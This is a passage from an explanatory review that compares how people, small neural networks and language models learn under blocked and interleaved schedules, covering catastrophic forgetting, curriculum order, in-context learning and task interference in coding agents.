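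With both additions and only 200 trials per task, the networks scored higher after blocked training than after mixed training (p < 0.0001). After mixed training, the networks, like people, did especially badly on items that required different answers in the two tasks.

The modellers had to build in a good deal to get this result. They supplied the task signal on separate inputs, and the Hebbian step could find it unaided only because it was the largest source of variation in the network's input. With the real tree pictures, the task signal was not the largest source, and training was unstable until they applied the Hebbian step only to connections from the task signals. They also chose α and the amount of random error to match people's choices.

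A more serious problem is that the learning rates were tuned separately for each schedule. The Hebbian rate was about eight times as high for blocked training as for mixed training. Some of the model's blocking advantage may come from this tuning, which a person could not do because they do not know the schedule in advance. The model shows that two fairly simple mechanisms can produce the human pattern, but not that people use them.

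### Language models trained on two skills

Forgetting also occurs in much larger networks, though it can be mild. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on pairs of mathematical skills, such as algebra and geometry. They used 622 examples of each skill, either one skill after the other or mixed together, and tested the model on both. Mixed training raised the sum of the two accuracies by 4.8 percentage points and did better than sequential training in 17 of 18 comparisons.

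About 76 percent of this difference came from the skill that the blocked schedule trained first. When Chen and colleagues scored only the second skill, the schedule's effect was too small to distinguish from noise. The loss is much smaller than in the tree-planting networks, perhaps because the model already knew some mathematics and the skills have much in common.

The result changed when the two halves of the training examples had incompatible answers to the same kind of problem. For instance, the answers were numerals in one half and words in the other. The table shows the model's accuracy on the kind of answer that came last in the blocked schedule.

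| The two halves of the examples | Lead of blocked over mixed training |
|---|---|
| Numerals in both | 0.9 points |
| Algebra and physics | −1.0 points |
| Numerals and words | 9.9 points |
| Arabic and Roman numerals | 11.8 points |
| Correct answers and answers with 1 added | 23.5 points |

Blocked training clearly beat mixed training only when the two halves of the training conflicted. It had no clear advantage when the halves covered subjects as different as algebra and physics, or when writing every answer in words made both halves harder. Chen and colleagues twice rebuilt the experiment with numerals and words, and blocked training led by 12.6 and 8.3 points. The order of the skills had a much less reliable effect. In the pair where order made the largest difference, the effect reversed when they repeated the training.

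Blocked training did not make the model much better at mathematics, however. When the two answer formats were numerals and words, combined accuracy on both differed by less than 0.2 points between the schedules. The blocked model mostly answered in the format it learned last, while the mixed model divided its answers between the two. This resembles the two-weight network whose tasks require different answers to the same input. The result isn't a blocking advantage in the sense used for people, because a test covering both formats shows almost no gain.

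The effect disappeared when each training problem stated which format to use. People in the tree-planting task always saw which garden they were in, so this kind of conflict cannot explain why they did better after blocked practice.

### Rules before exceptions

Ordinary networks can benefit from an ordered schedule when early trials prepare them for later ones. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort eight drawings of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions.

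Everyone had 240 trials with the same total number of exceptions. In one group the share of exceptions rose from zero to half during training, in another it fell from half to zero, and in a third it stayed at a quarter. The researchers also trained a small network on each person's sequence of trials. The table shows how many learners had mastered both the rule and the exceptions by the test, judging by their answers.

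| Exceptions during training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 65% | 51% |
| Constant | 44% | 41% |
| Decreasing | 19% | 29% |

The three schedules rank in the same order for people and networks. Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and internal noise to match people's accuracy, but the benefit of increasing exceptions appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of these settings they tried.

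They propose that learners first adopt the simple rule and stop using the other two features. Those features are then hard for a network to recover because the units that would detect them are barely active, so the weights change little. A high share of exceptions late in training helps bring the features back.

If so, the schedule should help most when a learner has more to undo. The researchers tested this with 1,027 people, who first learned to sort other bugs by either one feature or a combination of two. Increasing the exceptions then raised the share who mastered the new task from 42 to 79 percent in the one-feature group and from 51 to 73 percent in the two-feature group. Networks showed a similar difference, which disappeared when the researchers froze their hidden layers, and this supports the explanation.

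Half of the trials in the last part of this schedule still followed the rule, so it is not strictly blocked, and the continued training on the rule probably protects the networks from severe forgetting. Even so, the networks lost 2.4 percentage points on the bugs that followed the rule, whereas people improved on those bugs too. A further 48 trials with the usual mixture removed this loss and left an advantage of 4 points on the exceptions.

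An ordered schedule can also mislead both people and networks. In *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks*, by Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, people pressed one key for yellow dots moving up or blue dots moving down, and another key for the other two combinations. On the harmful schedule, most early trials might show yellow dots and most later ones blue. Learners can then usually choose the right key from direction alone while one colour dominates, but the key for each direction switches when the colour changes.

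In simulations of an equivalent task, 99.97 percent of networks scored above 65 percent at the end of this training. No network scored above 65 percent on the full task, and even very long further training did not bring them above chance. The schedule also impaired people's learning. Blocks can therefore harm people's learning when they hide how the parts of a task fit together, even though blocks helped people keep two gardens apart.

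### What ordinary weight learning lacks

Ordinary weight learning can reproduce the benefit of teaching a rule before its exceptions and the harm of a misleading order. It does not reproduce the tree-planting result, in which people who learned two separate tasks in strict blocks then did better on both together.

The 2023 model suggests that standard networks lack both protection for the first task's weights and a task signal that carries over between trials. Protecting the weights alone would let a network do as well after blocks as after mixed trials, but no better. Carrying over the task signal alone would make mixed training worse without preventing the forgetting. In that model, the blocking advantage depends on having both. A network that learns from context does not need the weight protection, since its weights do not change during the task.

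## The blocking advantage in learning from context

Fixed weights prevent catastrophic forgetting, but they don't explain why a network would do better on a blocked schedule than a mixed one. Russin and colleagues looked for this advantage in *transformers*, the networks of stacked attention layers behind most language models. They trained small transformers and also tested two large language models.

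### Two tasks written as text

Both tasks come from experiments with people, one using robots' lines and the other using treasure and coloured animals. In the category task, each line has one of eight lengths and one of eight slopes, and the 64 possible lines are divided into two categories. The transformer reads 32 of them with their labels, 16 from each category, and then labels another. In the rule-like version, only one feature matters. For example, short lines might belong to category A and long lines to B. In the rotated version, the boundary between the categories is turned by 45 degrees, so both features matter.

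The grid task is a text version of the treasure task. The input gives the locations of nine coloured animals, which fill one row and one column of the grid, and the transformer has to place the other 16. The rule-like version keeps the original rule, in which colour determines one coordinate and animal determines the other. Russin and colleagues also made a rotated version, which the original experiment with people did not include. In this version, changing either the colour or the animal changes both coordinates.

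All the examples in a block have the same answer in the category task, but each has a different answer in the grid task, where one feature stays constant and the other varies.

### Transformers trained from scratch

Russin and colleagues first trained new transformers on one task at a time, so the networks could learn only by changing their weights. After mixed training, these networks labelled about 98 percent or more of the studied lines correctly in both versions. After blocked training they scored exactly 50 percent, the score a network would get by giving every line the last block's label. On the grid, they placed all nine studied animals correctly after mixed training but only about half of them after blocked training. The interleaving advantage appeared with and without a simple rule, and catastrophic forgetting explains it.

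Networks given mixed training learned to label new lines, but networks on either schedule did badly on the 16 untaught animals. They had apparently memorised nine places without learning what colour and animal each contributed.

### Transformers first trained on 12,000 other tasks

To produce networks that could learn from context, Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 12,000 different tasks of the same kind, a procedure called *metalearning*. Each category task used two features from a pool of 200, with the labels A and B assigned at random. Each grid task shuffled the colours and animals and randomised which of the two features set which coordinate. Because the correct answers changed from task to task, a network could do well only by using the examples in its input. All 12,000 tasks were rule-like and had blocked examples.

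The researchers then froze the weights and gave the networks new tasks. The table shows the networks' accuracy on items that were not among the examples. These figures come from *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

| Task | Blocked examples | Interleaved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, rule-like | 99.1% | 88.9% |
| Categories, rotated | 70.9% | 62.8% |
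| Grid, rule-like | 100.0% | 23.3% |
| Grid, rotated | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Both rule-like tasks show a blocking advantage, modest for the categories (p = 0.019) and very large for the grid. The networks also did much better on the rule-like tasks than on the rotated ones. They may have reached their moderate scores on the rotated categories without combining length and slope, because if the boundary runs along the diagonal, a rule about length alone gives the right label for about three quarters of the lines.

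The perfect score on the grid is partly due to selection. Russin and colleagues trained ten networks for each task and dropped any that scored below 90 percent when learning from context. On the grid, only blocked, rule-like examples produced scores that high. The number of answers in the published results matches three networks with ten tasks each, so most of the ten were probably dropped. The remaining three clearly depended on blocking, but the average advantage from blocking across all ten may have been smaller.

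### When the weights can change as well

In the third stage, the metalearned networks kept the examples in their input and could also change their weights. On the rotated tasks, networks given a blocked schedule ended with 62 percent of the studied lines and 63 percent of the studied animals correct, while those given a mixed schedule got all of them right. The interleaving advantage returned, along with the forgetting that causes it. On the rule-like tasks with blocked examples, accuracy was high throughout.

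Russin and colleagues explain the difference by how much error is left for the weights to correct:

1. The transformer reads the examples and a new item. Before any weight changes, it gives the correct answer some probability p.
2. As in other training on probabilities, the weights change roughly in proportion to the error, 1 − p.
3. If the transformer has worked out the rule from the examples, p is close to 1, so the weights barely change and the second block does little damage.
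4. If the transformer cannot work out the answer from the examples, the error is large. The weights then move towards the answers in the current block, and the next block moves them away again.

A transformer can read examples in one order and update its weights in another, so the researchers also varied the two orders separately on the rule-like grid. Networks given blocked examples and mixed weight updates placed untaught animals well and forgot nothing. When the examples were mixed and the weight updates blocked, the networks placed untaught animals badly and forgot much of the previous block. This is the best evidence for the explanation because it traces the benefit of blocking to the order of the input and the harm to the order of the weight updates. People go through the trials in only one order, so an experimenter can't separate the two effects in them.

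Differences in testing weaken the resemblance to people. Russin and colleagues compared the schedules on new items before any weights had changed for the rule-like tasks, but on studied items after training for the rotated tasks. The human experiment with lines used the same test for both versions. In the rule-like category task, weight learning quickly made up for the poorer start with mixed examples, so the blocking advantage depends on testing early.

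The balance between the two kinds of learning can also change over long training. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines transformers in which in-context learning appears and later gives way to a strategy that relies more on the weights. In-context learning lasted when the examples in the input matched the item the network was asked about. Success in context may therefore only delay learning in the weights.

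### Flexibility against retention

If learning a task easily from context leaves little error for a network's weights to correct, the network should retain little of the task once the examples are removed. Russin and colleagues tested this by making the examples harder to use. While training the network on a new task, they hid each example from its attention layers with a fixed probability. They meant this to resemble overloading a person's working memory.

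The more examples the researchers hid, the worse the networks did on new items and the more slowly they learned the studied ones. Networks with more examples hidden made more errors while learning, so their weights changed more. When the researchers later removed all the examples and tested the networks on the studied items, the networks that had made the most errors remembered those items best. Adding random noise to the information that attention passes on, instead of hiding examples, gave the same pattern in both tasks.

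People show a similar trade-off. When they have more items to learn at once, they learn more slowly but remember the answers better afterwards, and brain recordings show stronger signs of prediction error during learning. But the networks' result also has a simpler explanation. A network that often trained with the examples hidden had practised answering without them, as the memory test required. The experiment does not separate the effect of this practice from the effect of making more errors.

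In larger systems, the two kinds of learning can work well together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports on language models that carried out tasks while learning in context from their earlier experience. Adding weight updates by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, raised average performance with every way of using the context that the researchers tried. Another update method, SDPO, lowered success on software repair tasks, so the benefit depends on how the weights change.

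### GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

Russin and colleagues gave the grid task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and the version of Llama 2 with about 70 billion weights. The input named ordinary colours and animals and gave their coordinates as numbers. The models had no special training for the task and needed no instructions beyond the nine examples. The table shows how many of the 16 untaught animals they placed correctly.

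| Model | Version | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Rule-like | 93.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rule-like | 96.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama 2 | Rotated | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rotated | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Both models did better with blocked examples on the rule-like grid, and both did poorly on the rotated grid. The blocking advantage is statistically significant for Llama 2 and for the two models combined, but not for GPT-3.5 alone (p about 0.1), because the researchers ran that model only five times, which gave 80 answers on each schedule.

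The schedule affected the language models much less than it affected the metalearned networks, whose accuracy fell from 100 to 23 percent when the examples were mixed. Those networks had trained only on blocked examples, whereas a language model is trained on text with examples in many different orders.

As with people, the language models' performance depended on which examples they were given. They did better when the nine examples came from the middle row and middle column of the grid than when they came from its two diagonals. Colour and animal change together along a diagonal, so it is impossible to tell from a single diagonal which feature sets which coordinate. This comparison changes the examples as well as their order, so it does not test blocking.

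Far more capable models have since replaced Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with them. A repeat would need a harder task. The two older models already scored well above 90 percent with blocked examples, so a current model might place every animal correctly in either order, which would hide any advantage of blocking.

Because of the cost, Russin and colleagues did not train the weights of these two models on the tasks. Their account predicts that training the weights on the rotated grid would produce an interleaving advantage, but this remains untested.

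### What produces the advantage

The blocking advantage in the metalearned networks came from the order of the examples in the 12,000 tasks. When Russin and colleagues repeated the metalearning with the examples of every grid task in random order, the networks learned new tasks well from both blocked and mixed examples. In-context learning therefore does not produce the advantage automatically.

They point out that random shuffling can produce a blocked order, so a network that handles every order will handle blocks. This is reasonable for the grid, where about one shuffle in 63 puts a complete row or column first. But with the 32 lines of the category task, only about one shuffle in 300 million would separate the categories completely, so a network would have to be generally insensitive to order to perform well on blocks.

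The preference for simple rules also came from training. Networks that metalearned on rotated grids learned new rotated grids from context, with a blocking advantage, and did poorly on rule-like grids. When their weights could change, the rule-like grid now caused forgetting, though less severely than before. A task is "rule-like" for these networks if it resembles the tasks they trained on. For people, whether a task is rule-like may depend partly on which features they are used to treating separately.

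A different kind of model supports the idea that the better schedule depends on what the learner expects. The network in *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) infers which hidden situation it is in, with a bias toward the current situation continuing. When this bias was strong, the network did better after blocked training than after mixed training, as people do when learning schemas. Weakening the bias lowered performance after blocked training and raised it after mixed training.

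Researchers have not established why GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 show the advantage. Russin and colleagues speculate that it comes from ordinary text, since writers tend to put related examples next to each other and readers can draw conclusions from them in sequence. This is plausible, but nobody controlled the order of the text these models trained on. Researchers could test the idea by training two small language models on the same documents, with related passages kept together for one and scattered for the other, and comparing them on the grid task.

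Blocking is unlikely to help language models in general, because it can also lower their accuracy. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave a version of Llama 2 examples of short customer requests with 151 possible labels, such as "meal suggestion". With 1,169 examples in the input, grouping them by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points compared with random order. With few examples, grouping made little difference because most labels appeared only once or not at all.

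The weights stayed fixed in that experiment, so an interleaving advantage does not require catastrophic forgetting. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model needs to process examples with different labels close together. This resembles the idea that people learn categories by contrasting neighbouring items. The model was also much smaller than the Llama 2 that Russin and colleagues tested, and its input was far longer, so several differences could explain the opposite results.

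One likely reason is that the tasks differ in what changes within a block. In the customer requests, every example in a block has the same label, so neighbouring examples do not show how labels differ. On the grid, neighbouring examples have different answers, and only one feature changes between them. Russin and colleagues did not give the language models the category task, in which each block has only one label. Testing the same model on both tasks would show whether this difference matters.

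### Switching tasks within one input

In the grid task, both blocks follow the same rule. Blocks in context can cause trouble when the second block follows a different rule from the first. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the outputs of linear and quadratic functions from example inputs and outputs. The researchers then gave the transformers up to 20 examples of a linear function, followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, and had them predict another value of the quadratic function.

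With no linear examples, three or more quadratic ones usually brought the error close to zero. The error on the quadratic function grew with the number of linear examples that came first. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before. The same happened when the quadratic function came first. A long block of one task can therefore interfere with the next even though no weights change.

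Training again affected the result, because each training input contained examples of only one function. The networks had never been trained on a switch, and their training favored treating everything in the input as one function. Networks that trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones later recovered fastest after a switch to a quadratic function. They did worse when the switch went the other way, so part of the reason may be that they had lost some of what they had learned about linear functions. Rød and colleagues warn against applying their figures to large language models.

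They also did not compare blocked with mixed examples, so their experiment shows that switching tasks lowers performance but does not show an interleaving advantage. The size of the drop depends on the baseline. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) uses an input with earlier examples of the same task, whereas previous work used an input with no earlier examples. With same-task examples in the baseline, the drop includes the loss of useful examples as well as any harm from irrelevant ones. Even relevant examples can lower performance. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that adding examples of two simple tasks could make models worse at combining them, though larger models got worse mainly on the harder combinations.

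Old information in a context can also disrupt the recall of new information, the reverse of catastrophic forgetting. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, lists in which each of 46 categories repeatedly received a new value. "Visual art", for example, might first be impressionism and later baroque. After 300 values per category, the models recalled the first value 25 percent of the time and the latest 3 percent. All 39 were better overall at recalling first values, though the difference was small for Claude 4.5 Opus. The layout may explain some of this difference, since the first values were together at the start of the list while the latest ones were scattered among other updates.

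Spreading out practice on a task can make the task easier to remember. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on sequences in which each item made certain next items more likely. The models saw 500 steps of a target sequence either in one run or in five runs of 100, separated by other sequences. After a further distracting sequence, they predicted the target better if they had seen it in separate runs. Gaps of 100 to 400 steps worked best. Small networks that learned the same sequences by changing their weights gained little from the gaps.

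This seems to favour alternation, but the experiment measured memory for only one of the sequences, and runs of 100 steps are still long blocks. Labels marking the target sequence helped most when practice was spread out. The models may therefore have learned to use the labels to find the relevant parts of the input, a skill they could practise only when the target sequence returned.

Alternating between tasks lowers performance in a more practical setting. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current coding agents, language models that write and run software, on 200 programming tasks. Each agent received the requests for a task either without interruption or mixed with requests for four other unfinished tasks. The interruptions lowered the success rate by 11.5 percentage points on average, and by 6 to 15 points for individual agents. The agents confused the requirements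 of different tasks and lost track of what they had already done.

The uninterrupted sessions left out the other four tasks, so longer inputs rather than alternation may explain some of the loss. A fair blocked schedule would include all five tasks and finish each before starting the next. Chang and colleagues recovered 5.5 to 15.5 points by adding a program that selected the relevant history and summarised the state of each task. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in separating the tasks. The experiment also measured how well agents completed their work rather than how well they learned a rule.

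None of these experiments tests Kamin's effect. The explanation for why success in context holds back weight learning resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule, since an answer that is already correct leaves little error. But the competition here is between two ways of learning the same answer, rather than between two cues as in Kamin's design. Colour and animal always occur together on the grid, but neither is redundant because each supplies a coordinate. An experimenter could adapt the category task to Kamin's design by first training a network on lines that differ only in length, then adding a slope that always agrees with the length, and finally testing it on slope alone. A second network, trained first on an unrelated feature, would serve as the control.
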